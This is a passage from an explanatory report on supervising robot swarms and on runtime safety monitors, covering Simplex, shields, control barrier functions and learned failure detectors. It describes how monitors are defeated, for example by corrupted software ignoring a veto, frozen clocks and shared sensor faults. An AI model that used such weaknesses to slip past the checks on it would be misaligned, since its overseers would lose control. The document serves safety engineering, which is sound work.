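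The robots searched the town for printed markers that stood for hostile people, explosives and useful information. Some markers could disable a robot by radio until a "medic" revived it. A single swarm commander worked in a building with no view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a tabletop model. The commander could start a prepared mission plan in stages or issue "tactics", such as inspecting the outside of a building. Software normally chose suitable robots near the target, and each robot planned its own route.

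Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. On their scale of 0 to 100, a score of 60 or more counts as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates over 12 shifts, 377 (about 3%) reached that level, which is roughly half an hour out of 17 hours.

Overload varied widely around the average. On the day distinguished visitors came, the team wanted as many robots in the air as possible. When many robots launch at once, some usually block each other, and commanders normally wait for the robots to resolve this themselves. This time the commander stepped in early to spread the swarm over the town. In the 35 minutes the visitors watched, 16% of the estimates showed overload, compared with 5% afterwards. Pressure from being watched probably contributed, since stress raises heart and breathing rates, which the estimates use.

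The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on a day when the radio network kept failing and the commander was trying to restore the system. Later in that shift, drones began to fall out of the sky, probably because of the wind, and the commander could not order the others home until position data came back. A commander recalled "flying blind" on another occasion, when the data was at least half a minute old.

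Both commanders found picking individual robots tiring. In some shifts the swarm mixed real robots with simulated ones, and the software would assign either. One commander then had to select only simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew standing near the real ones. This commander described feeling "red lined" when they had to issue such commands continually. The job was manageable while the commander could trust the software to choose robots, but became much harder when the commander had to select them individually from a swarm of a hundred.

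The "Yes!" needs some qualification. The count of 100 includes simulated vehicles. On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 74 different real robots in the first 35 minutes and reached 103 only after the team had added 30 simulated ones. The largest group of real robots, 140, had two commanders. Other people changed batteries, revived robots and watched for danger. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week. Adams and colleagues could not measure visual workload, because an eye tracker did not fit with the headset, so they used values from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. Those values may seriously underestimate the visual workload of a commander watching a hundred robots.

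The exercise still shows that a trained person can direct a very large swarm with group commands, in bad weather and with unreliable equipment. A second OFFSET system, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), similarly aimed to let one operator command more than 150 vehicles. The evidence is weaker on whether the commander would notice one robot doing something wrong, and none of the workload figures measure this.

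Adams sees delivery drones as a possible civilian use. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams argues that they make business sense at scale only if one person can be responsible for many. The standard US rule for small drones, Part 107, limits a pilot to flying one at a time. The FAA can waive this limit, as it does for drone light shows, and some delivery companies have separate approvals to fly several drones per pilot.

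### Swarm plans from written or spoken intent

The commanders at Fort Campbell could not easily change a mission plan once it was running. Language models may make this easier, because an operator can describe a new goal in words and let software work out the steps. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, built a system of this kind for emergencies at a chemical plant. It works roughly as follows:

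1. Robots report what they find, such as a fire or an injured person.
2. Temporal logic determines which orders of tasks the mission's rules allow. For instance, "fight no fires until the injured are safe" could be written (¬fight) U safe, where U means "until".
3. A language model proposes several sequences of steps for each task, using the rules and a store of background knowledge.
4. The operator checks the proposals and can choose, edit or reject them.
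5. An optimiser assigns the steps to particular robots and revises the assignment as conditions change.

Language models often put tasks in a forbidden order when they write long plans, and the logic prevents this. The logic cannot detect that a permitted plan is unwise, so the system leaves that judgment to the operator. When a plan runs into trouble, for example because a drone cannot find the metal mesh needed to smother a gas fire, the system proposes an alternative and asks for the operator's attention.

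In simulations with 40 robots, the system completed 96% of its tasks, compared with 76% for the best rival method. Without the operator's checks, the number of completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4 and the quality score of the plans fell from 9.8 to 5.9 out of 10, but planning took 2.5 seconds instead of 15.2.

In a study with 18 volunteers, the system cut planning time from 101 seconds to 48 for the 15 without relevant expertise. Chen and colleagues also report that it lowered stress, but their figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives a 49% fall in physiological stress, but in the results section the 49% refers to questionnaire ratings and the fall in stress is 11.2%.

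Chen and colleagues describe the operator's involvement as sparse, but in their main simulation the operator performed 140 actions in the interface in 11 minutes, or about one every five seconds. Many of these identified or verified things that the robots had seen. Planning by hand would have taken more work, but this operator had little time to think about each plan. The trial with real robots used only eight, with three operators. That is fewer than three robots each, and Chen and colleagues cite evidence that performance can suffer when one person supervises more than about three. The system also assumes that robots can reliably carry out steps such as "fetch water", which is often untrue.

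*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model less power. The model translates a person's intent into a structured internal language and helps the person review evidence, but makes no consequential decisions. Specialised models propose actions, a rules engine can veto them, and a person approves the consequential ones. The company behind GURU has used it to coordinate simulated teams of 200 aircraft.

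At that size, requests for approval start to queue again. If each of 200 aircraft needed one approval every ten minutes, the operator would have to make a decision every three seconds on average. A person can carefully consider a plan for the whole group, or the few actions that depart from it, but not every action by each aircraft.

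## Safety monitors: a separate layer that can block or replace an action

Even a person who watches only one aircraft may be unable to step in. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned about the altitude, and an instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to recover. Neither woke the student, but the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that the system recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

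### The four parts of a monitor

Auto GCAS is a safety monitor that checks a pilot instead of an automated controller. Four parts define a safety monitor. The right-hand column gives a possible version of each part for the robot arm at the cluttered shelf.

| Part | Auto GCAS | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | The aircraft's motion and a stored map of the terrain | Joint positions and speeds, and force at the fingertips |
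| The condition it checks | The predicted recovery path clears the ground by a margin | The hand stays inside its workspace and grips below a set force |
| What it may do | Take over the flying | Reduce or block a command |
| Its fallback | Roll level and pull up at 5 g | Hold still |

An automated controller chooses actions to complete a task, while a safety monitor intervenes only to keep its condition true. Alarms and logs are not monitors in this sense because they cannot block or replace an action. An alarm, such as a spoken cockpit warning, works only if someone responds, and investigators read a log too late to affect the flight it records, though it can help improve later ones. Robotaxi companies sometimes call the employee who rides in a car its "safety monitor", but that employee is a safety driver, with a person's reaction time and attention span.

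A monitor that waits for its condition to fail acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, but it is going to. They therefore separate the states that the rules allow from the smaller set of safe states, from which the machine can obey the rules indefinitely. For a vehicle at distance d from a wall, with speed v and maximum braking a, the safe states are those where

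v² ≤ 2ad

A robot that can brake at 1 metre per second squared can travel at 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres from a wall and still stop in time. At 3 metres per second it would need 4.5 metres to stop. The main monitor designs differ in how they determine which states are safe and in what they do when the robot reaches the limit of those states.

### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

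The Simplex architecture pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers trust. Lui Sha described the idea in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with a fast, unverified sorting program and a slow one that has been proven correct. The system runs the fast program, prevents it from changing the items themselves, and checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the output is always correct and usually quick.

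A command to a machine is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no correct answer to compare it with. Simplex checks only whether the machine could still be rescued afterwards. In each cycle:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates the state that the machine would reach if it carried out the command for one cycle.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback controller could keep the machine safe from that state onwards.
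4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over.

Suppose the robot is 2 metres from the wall, moving at 1.9 metres a second, and its main controller commands it to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. A tenth of a second later it would be moving at 2 metres a second, 1.8 metres from the wall, but it would need 2 metres to stop. The monitor therefore brakes now. After a tenth of a second of braking, the robot is moving at 1.8 metres a second and needs only 1.6 metres to stop.

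Engineers can do the third step in two ways. One is to work out the safe states in advance, which leaves little to compute while the machine runs, but for complicated machines the calculation becomes intractable or gives far too conservative a result. The other is to have the monitor simulate the fallback manoeuvre in every cycle, as Auto GCAS does with its roll and pull-up. This works better for complicated machines, but the forecast becomes less reliable as the manoeuvre gets longer.

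The Boeing 777 uses a version of this arrangement. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the states that the secondary controller can handle.

That condition is also the main drawback of Simplex, because an overly cautious fallback limits what a capable controller can do. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) reduces this problem by giving a mobile robot several fallback controllers and choosing between them according to the context. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify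 the fallback controller in advance. Its monitor checks each escape plan that the fallback proposes and stores the latest one that passed. If the next plan fails the check, the machine follows the stored one, so even a neural network that is sometimes wrong can serve as the fallback.

A Simplex monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the main controller. If it returns control as soon as the machine is safe again, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out motors and alarms passengers. Many monitors therefore keep the fallback controller active until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

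### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance, and they like it because it offers a way to certify aircraft containing software that can't be certified itself. In commercial aviation, a failure that would break a stringent safety constraint must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no test programme could show that a neural network meets this limit. A manufacturer can instead certify the monitor and its fallback, and leave the neural network uncertified.

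*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes the industry standard for doing this. An input manager checks the incoming data for consistency, a safety monitor watches the uncertified function for misbehaviour, a switch changes controllers, and a recovery function provides the fallback. All four must meet the level of assurance that the uncertified function would otherwise have needed. The manufacturer must also show that, at every speed, altitude or other condition in which the function will operate, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback can deal with it. If either is missing, the manufacturer must add it or rule out operation under that condition.

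The current version, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also covers cases in which a person serves as the monitored function or as the fallback. Being monitored suits a pilot well, as the F-16 shows, but using a person as the fallback brings back the out-of-the-loop problem.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. They put collision prevention last because pilots can turn the system off, and one told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make them do so. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. The engineers used the results to limit Auto GCAS to intervening no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, by which time an alert pilot would already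 have acted.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Controlled flight into the ground accounts for three-quarters of F-16 deaths, and the laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. Few safety monitors have such a good record in service. This system's task is easier because the ground does not move and one manoeuvre works almost everywhere.

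### Shields for learned policies

A policy that learns by trial and error makes many of its worst mistakes during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed a monitor called a shield that works during and after training. It can sit before the policy and give it a list of safe actions, or after the policy and replace any unsafe action with a safe one. The second placement also works with a policy that nobody can retrain.

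Software builds the shield before the machine starts:

1. Engineers write the safety rule in temporal logic.
2. They write a rough model of everything that the surroundings might do.
3. The software combines the two into a game in which the surroundings may make the worst move that the model permits.
4. It finds every state from which the machine can avoid breaking the rule, whatever the surroundings do.
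5. The shield then permits only those actions that are certain to lead to one of these states.

One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at the maximum rate could add 6. It also keeps at least 4 litres in the tank, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3. The software derived both limits by looking ahead, so nobody had to write them into the rule.

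In a simulated driving task, a policy with a shield never crashed and learned faster than one without a shield, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented every rule violation without changing the policy's performance.

These proofs depend on the model. The game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the machine, so the shield's guarantee no longer holds once the surroundings do something the engineers left out of it. If a faulty pipe delivers 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can flood the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method, and argue that it is unavoidable.

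*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model automatically and lets the user adjust how strict the shield is. But it generates the model by converting the code that already defines the rules of small grid worlds, and no such code exists for a storeroom shelf.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function changes a command only as much as safety requires. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe set with a function h that is positive inside it, zero at its edge and negative outside. In its simplest form, the monitor requires

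ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The machine may approach the edge, but ever more slowly as it gets closer.

Take a robot that must stay at least 1 metre from a wall. If d is its distance from the wall, then h = d − 1. With α = 0.5 per second, its speed towards the wall must satisfy

v ≤ 0.5 × (d − 1)

At 5 metres the limit is 2 metres a second. The monitor cuts a command of 3 metres a second to 2, and lets a command of 1.5 through unchanged. At 3 metres the limit is 1 metre a second, and at 1 metre it is zero. For more complicated machines, the monitor searches in each cycle for the command that meets the condition and is closest to the original.

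The rule also helps the robot recover from small errors. If a slip leaves it 0.8 metres from the wall, the limit becomes −0.1 metres a second, so the robot has to back away at least that fast.

The calculation assumes that the robot can change speed as fast as the rule requires. To follow the limit down from 5 metres, it must initially slow by 1 metre per second squared. If a wet floor limits braking to 0.3 metres per second squared, a robot moving at 2 metres per second needs 6.7 metres to stop, so it hits the wall even though it never received a forbidden command. The designer has to include the braking limit in the condition or choose a smaller α.

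Researchers disagree about how smoothly such monitors work. Hobbs and colleagues recommend barrier functions partly because they avoid the abrupt switching of Simplex, while Jäger and colleagues say that filters that optimise each command introduce rapid switching of their own. The mathematics supports Hobbs and colleagues, but noisy measurements or slow computation could still make a real machine jerk.

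### What each guarantee assumes

All three designs come with proofs, and each proof holds only under certain conditions.

| Design | Sensors | Model | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Measure the machine's state to within a known error | Predicts the next state and the path of the rescue | Works from every state in which the monitor might call on it |
| Shield | Identify the current state in the model correctly | Includes everything that the surroundings can do | At least one safe action always exists |
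| Control barrier function | Measure distance and speed accurately enough | Describes how the machine responds to commands | Motors and brakes can deliver the corrected command |

A sensor error can make any of them fail. If the robot's range sensor reads 1.2 metres too far, the robot would hit the wall, because the barrier function's stopping point, a measured distance of 1 metre, would be 20 centimetres beyond the wall's surface. A buffer absorbs errors of a known size, but it shrinks the space in which the machine can work.

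The right fallback depends on the machine and the situation. A wheeled robot can stop and a small drone can hover. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so it might circle, and a spacecraft might move to an orbit that stays clear of its neighbours. Auto GCAS does not pull up during landing or mid-air refuelling, when a sudden climb could cause an accident. A robotaxi can safely stop in a quiet street, but stopping in front of a fire engine is much less safe.

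A proof about a safety monitor covers only the condition written into the monitor. For example, a monitor that limits a robot arm's speed and grip force will let the arm deliver the wrong bottle if it stays within those limits.

### When the controller and the monitor fail together

The usual argument for a separate monitor is that it and the controller will rarely fail together. If the controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 tasks, and the monitor misses one mistake in 100, both fail once in 100,000 tasks. Multiplying the rates this way is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the controller does.

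Suppose instead that 30% of the controller's failures have a cause that also disables the monitor, such as glare in a camera that both use. The rate at which both fail is then

0.001 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0003

or about one task in 3,300. The monitor makes the machine about three times safer instead of a hundred times. Improving the monitor hardly helps. If it missed only one in 1,000 of the other failures, the joint rate would still be about one in 3,300. Cutting the shared causes from 30% to 3% would bring it to about one in 25,000. A second sensor of a different kind may therefore be a better investment than a cleverer monitor.

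Shared causes of failure can be hard to spot on a diagram. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) tested a safety monitor on simulated drones by deliberately corrupting the drones' software. In the first version, the monitor ran separately and judged each command correctly, but it relied on the flight-command software to enforce its veto. The corrupted software ignored the veto and flew the drone into a building in all ten runs, at nearly 5 metres a second. The second version kept the same monitor and condition but added an independent gate between the software and the autopilot, which passed on only approved commands. The drone then stopped about 6 metres short of the building in all ten runs.

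The monitor also had a weakness in its clock, which was meant to help it block commands when sensor readings became too old. When Borghoff and colleagues froze the clock at a plausible time, the monitor never flagged sensors that had stopped sending data. With the clock stuck at zero, it kept a healthy drone on the ground. In a separate incident, two drones collided while their monitors were running, because each drone had a single forward-facing proximity beam and approached from outside the other's beam.

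The monitor in these experiments ran on the same computer as the software it checked, so they don't show what would happen if that computer failed. Borghoff and colleagues intend the real monitor to be an analogue circuit. Sha similarly requires that faults in Simplex's complex software cannot corrupt or delay the simple controller.

Monitors also need to check themselves. If a navigation sensor failed, Auto GCAS could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To prevent this, it tests its inputs and does not activate if a system it depends on has failed.

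### Monitors that learn

Rules work for quantities that a sensor can measure, such as distance, speed and force. Learned monitors are meant to cover conditions that no one has a formula for, such as whether a robot is fumbling a grasp or a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. Anomaly detectors are trained to recognise normal operation and flag departures from it, while vision-language models assess from images whether a scene is safe.

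In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested two vision-language models on driving simulator images with the car's planned path drawn on them. The models had to predict whether the path would lead to a collision within 2.5 seconds. Before calibration, they missed most of the dangerous paths. The researchers then calibrated the models using examples with known outcomes.

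To calibrate the alarm, one can, for example, rank 99 paths that ended in a collision from most to least dangerous by the model's danger score, and set the alarm threshold at the score of the 90th. A new dangerous path then has at least a 90% chance of setting off the alarm, provided that it comes from the same mix of situations as the 99. Marques and colleagues also gave more weight to examples that resembled the current scene, and used a small classifier that takes the model's internal state as input instead of its answer.

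Other monitors watch robot arms. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) looks for signs of failure inside the neural network that controls the robot. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines two monitors. One checks whether the robot's successive actions are consistent with each other, and the other is a vision-language model that watches video of the task.

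| Monitor | Dangerous cases it caught | False alarms in harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen model, driving, uncalibrated | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Cosmos model, driving, uncalibrated | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen model, driving, calibrated | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos model, driving, calibrated | 88.4% | 44.5% |
| Internal features, robot tasks | 99% | 3% |
| Consistency check and video model, robot tasks | 100% | 13% |

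The calibrated driving monitors catch nearly nine in ten dangerous paths, but they also raise an alarm on about half of the harmless ones. About one path in six in the test was dangerous. If only one in 1,000 were, as might happen on an ordinary road, roughly one in 580 of the Qwen model's alarms would be for a dangerous path. The 90% guarantee also depends on an assumption that Marques and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in the test, which used scenarios absent from the calibration, although the results came close to the target.

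The robot monitors look much better, but their results depend heavily on the setting. On a physical robot, the monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* had a false-alarm rate of 13%. It ranked a failed attempt as more suspicious than a successful one 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The uncertainty range for that 84% was wide, from 64% to 100%, and the monitor had at most 14 failures per task to learn from. A monitor that reads the controller's own network may also share that network's errors. If the network mistakes one bottle for another, its internal features may look normal to the monitor.

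Different signals tend to catch different failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) used two signals that need little compute. One worked well when a robot moved jerkily, and the other when it kept repeating the same failed action. Only the combination was reliable across tasks. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* used a consistency check that caught 99% of erratic failures. It added a video model because a robot that smoothly does the wrong thing still passes the consistency check. That model, from the 2024 generation, raised many false alarms when given a single image instead of video, because a half-finished task looks like a failed one in a still image.

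A correct alarm can also come too late. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time a monitor spends on diagnosis may cause the collision the monitor is meant to prevent. Some lightweight monitors respond in less than 100 milliseconds, during which a robot moving at 2 metres a second travels less than 20 centimetres. If the monitor took two seconds, the robot would travel 4 metres. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) compared three models and found that the one that assessed the current situation most accurately did not always give the earliest or most useful warning.

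### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

The value of an alarm depends on the fallback as well as on the monitor, but detection rates don't measure what happens after the alarm. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) repeatedly returned a simulated robot to saved moments in its attempts and tried different responses from each, in 128,340 trials. In one set of 66 failed attempts, 14 included a moment when carrying on would still have had at least an even chance of success. When the robot could also let go, back off and try again, the number rose to 34. In other settings, the same manoeuvre made success less likely.

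They also calculated how many false alarms a monitor can afford if its fallback is to stop and start again. In simplified form, let p be the share of attempts that fail, S the time saved by stopping a failure early, and W the time wasted by stopping a good attempt. Stopping is worthwhile if the false-alarm rate is below

pS / ((1 − p)W)

If 10% of attempts fail, stopping a failing attempt saves 20 seconds and a false alarm wastes 100 seconds, a monitor saves time overall only if it raises false alarms in fewer than 2.2% of successful attempts. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found limits of 2.0% to 3.3% in their own tests, even for an ideal detector that recognises every failure immediately. The real monitors passed standard accuracy measures in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on their alarms was not better than ignoring them in any of 15 comparisons.

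Every failure in those tests was a robot running out of time, which caused only delay. If each failure broke a bottle of solvent, and stopping early saved 300 seconds of cleanup, the limit in the example would rise to 33%. Where a failure could injure someone, even a monitor with many false alarms may be worth having, especially if its fallback is mild. A driving monitor that flags half of all harmless paths as dangerous would be intolerable if it braked hard each time, but it might be useful if it only eased off the accelerator. For now, learned monitors are therefore better suited to slowing a machine down or requesting human help, with hard limits on distance, speed and force left to a rule that engineers can check.

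## Where a monitor attaches to a person and a machine, and to a swarm

A safety monitor can check only what passes through the point where engineers attach it. There are at least four such points between an operator's hand and a robot's motors, and a monitor can also watch the operator. For the robot arm at the cluttered shelf, the choice looks like this:

| Where the monitor attaches | What it could catch | What it would miss | Mode that needs it most |
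|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's commands | A hand movement that would knock over the next bottle | A careful reach for the wrong bottle | Teleoperation |
| The blended command | A path into the cardboard box, halfway between two clear routes | An operator and software that agree on the wrong bottle | Shared control |
| The plan | Pulling out a bottle while the box is leaning on it | A bottle that slips once the arm has started | Supervisory control |
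| The final motor command | Too much grip force, or a jerk caused by faulty software | Whether the movement serves any purpose | All three |
| The operator's state | An operator who is asleep or overloaded | An alert operator who is mistaken | Supervisory control |

### The operator's commands

Robots could spare electricians from working close to live equipment, but the switch a robot needs to operate is often next to an identical one. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) put a monitor on the operator's commands. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and moves the arms of a humanoid facing two switches on a wall.

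A monitor that kept the robot's tool away from every switch would stop the robot from doing its job. The operator therefore selects a target switch, and the software removes it from the obstacle map built from the robot's head camera images. A control barrier function then keeps the tool at least 5 centimetres from everything else on the map. If the tool reaches this boundary while the operator is still pushing towards the wrong switch, the arm returns to its starting position. It moves again only after the operator recalibrates it and gives an explicit command.

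In each of 12 rounds, with the power off, the operator tried to work the target switch and then deliberately steered towards the other one. The tool never touched the wrong switch. The operator worked the target in ten rounds. In the other two, the operator had just changed targets and the arm could not reach the new one.

The monitor's weakness is that it relies on the operator's choice of target. If the operator selects the wrong switch, the monitor allows access to that switch and blocks access to the right one. Electricity companies deal with this error separately by having the worker check the device's nameplate and location before touching it.

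The monitor also relies on a map that the software makes only once. In a simulation of the push-button task, the robot using the old map still pressed the right button after the panel moved 30 millimetres. After the panel turned 5 degrees, the robot went through all the motions without pressing anything. This failure is fairly harmless, but Liu and colleagues ran each of these tests only once with the old map.

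Permission to touch the target can also be too broad. When the simulated monitor allowed the hand to touch any part of the target, three of nine runs had forbidden contact, such as a middle finger hitting the guard around the button. All nine runs were safe when the monitor allowed only the tip of the index finger to touch the button, compared with five of nine without a monitor.

A monitor can also check things other than distance. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a learned monitor that stops an operator from spilling an open bag of sweets. The monitor overrides a sharp upward pull when the operator grips the bag by its base, but it only slows side-to-side movement.

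### The blended command

In shared control, the operator's commands are the wrong place to attach a monitor, because blending two safe commands can still cause a collision, as it did at the pillar.

*A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) puts the monitor after the step that combines the operator's target for the robot's hand with the software's own. The software then looks for joint angles that bring the hand close to the combined target while keeping the arm clear of obstacles.

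Ten people used the system in virtual reality to move three cubes into a basket through clutter. Without the monitor, assistance tended to increase collisions. Adding the monitor reduced them, but participants had the fewest collisions when they used the monitor without assistance. Guler and colleagues do not claim that these differences are statistically significant. Some participants preferred teleoperation without assistance or obstacle avoidance, while others preferred assistance with the monitor.

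The monitor did not prevent every collision. In trials without a person, the arm had to follow a path through a narrow frame, and the path was designed to clip the edges. The arm averaged 44.1 collisions with no obstacle avoidance, 19.3 when the software penalized closeness to obstacles, and 16.8 with the monitor. In theory, barrier functions prevent all collisions, but this version works in steps and approximates curves with straight lines, so the arm can cut across a corner between steps.

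### The plan

A supervisor may take only a few seconds to approve a plan that will keep a robot busy for ten minutes. A monitor can check the plan first. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) introduces SafeGate, which checks the instruction before there is a plan. It can authorise the instruction, ask a person for missing information, or reject it because nothing could prevent the hazard. For example, it might ask which bottle is meant by "fetch the solvent" and refuse "put the solvent on the heater". Authorised tasks come with a list of conditions, and SafeGate checks the robot's plans against them before the robot acts.

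A command that is safe in itself can still prevent a car from completing its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes checking whether a car could still reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget if it followed a command. A collision monitor would allow a long detour on an empty road, even if the car then had too little charge to finish.

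No check on a plan can anticipate everything that happens during its execution. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the examples of objects that slip, people who walk in and sensors that fail. Strict checks can also prevent a system from completing its task, and *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites evidence of this from software agents whose unsafe actions were blocked.

The supervisor's approval is a further check, but it is hard to test. In an experiment in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, a gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, and all such requests went ahead when the researchers removed the gate. The experiment shows that the gate blocks high-risk requests until they are approved, but because a random signal stood in for the person, it provides no evidence that people approve the right ones. A monitor that filters out the worst plans could even make supervisors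 less careful, because they would learn that the plans they see are usually fine.

### The final motor command

A monitor placed just before the motors covers mistakes from every earlier stage, including faults in the software that carries commands between stages. Its exact position matters, because in Borghoff and colleagues' tests the monitor's veto protected a drone with corrupted flight software only when an independent gate enforced it.

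The drawback is that little information about the task is left at this point. A grip strong enough for a two-litre bottle may crush a glass vial, and a torque command doesn't identify which one the hand is holding. The limits must therefore be loose enough to allow every legitimate job, so this monitor is useful as a last check but inadequate on its own.

### The operator's state

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) calls for robots to monitor whether their human teammates understand the situation, so the robots can help teammates who don't. Some systems estimate an operator's workload from heart rate or brain activity and shift work to the machine when the load is too high. According to *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026), others estimate it from the surroundings, such as the traffic around a driver, and need no sensors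 on the person.

Supervisory control needs this kind of monitor most because a supervisor does nothing both when satisfied and when asleep. In teleoperation, by contrast, the arm stops if its operator falls asleep.

These measurements cannot detect a mistaken belief. The remote agent who answered "No" about the school bus in Austin may well have been alert and looking at the screen. A system can also easily respond badly to a correct reading. Handing control to an overloaded operator makes matters worse, so the machine should slow down, go to its fallback or call someone else. Where possible, checking the machine's behaviour directly is better. Auto GCAS saved the F-16 pilot without measuring whether the pilot was conscious.

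### When the monitor and the operator disagree

Suppose the robot arm is on a wheeled base, and the storeroom has a 12-metre strip that robots may not enter because people work there. The operator orders the robot across, and the monitor stops it at the edge. In one case, someone has collapsed on the far side, the robot is carrying a first-aid kit, and the strip is empty. In the other, the video froze three seconds ago and someone has since stepped into the strip. In both cases, the operator sees an empty strip and is equally confident.

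| Rule | Rescue | Stale picture |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor prevails | The robot waits at the edge and the kit does not arrive | The robot waits at the edge and nobody is hurt |
| The operator prevails | The robot crosses at full speed | The robot may hit the person |
| The operator may override within limits | The robot crosses slowly | The robot refuses to enter, or enters slowly and stops before it reaches the person |

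The third rule does best because it separates two conditions that the monitor was enforcing together. The ban on entering the strip is a general policy, and the operator may know that it does more harm than good today. But the robot's own sensors can detect whether someone is standing in front of it better than a distant operator can. An override should therefore lift the ban and leave the collision check in place.

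The monitor should also limit the robot's speed. If the robot detects a person reliably from 1 metre away, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it can travel at 1.2 metres a second, because it then covers 0.24 metres while reacting and 0.72 while braking, or 0.96 metres in total. It would have to go slower if the person might walk towards it. Crossing the strip takes 10 seconds at that speed, compared with 6 at 2 metres a second, which is a small delay even in a rescue.

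An override can also depend on how old the operator's information is. In Borghoff and colleagues' simulated drone system, a supervisor must authorise each mission, and both the authorisation and the evidence behind it expire. The mission went ahead in every run when the authorisation came no more than 10 seconds after the evidence, but never when the delay was 20 seconds, because the evidence expired after about 18. A short expiry time rushes the supervisor, while a long one allows decisions based on old information. The evidence is also hard to date correctly. The software dated a confirmed threat from when it combined the sensor reports, so a camera image up to about two seconds old could count as new.

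The third rule works less well when the collision check is wrong. If dirt on a lens looks like an obstacle, the operator needs to override the sensor that the limits depend on. The monitor could then let the robot creep forward with so little speed and force that contact would do no harm, but that is impossible for an aircraft and often for a car.

A monitor with final authority over commands also needs a way to recover from its own failures. Most of the pauses that Liu and colleagues' monitor imposed were too short to notice, but one lasted 61 seconds. The tool had crossed the edge of the box that represented the wrong switch on the map. The software could not calculate a safe direction from there, so it rejected every command until the operator requested a return to the starting position, which worked because it bypasses the monitor.

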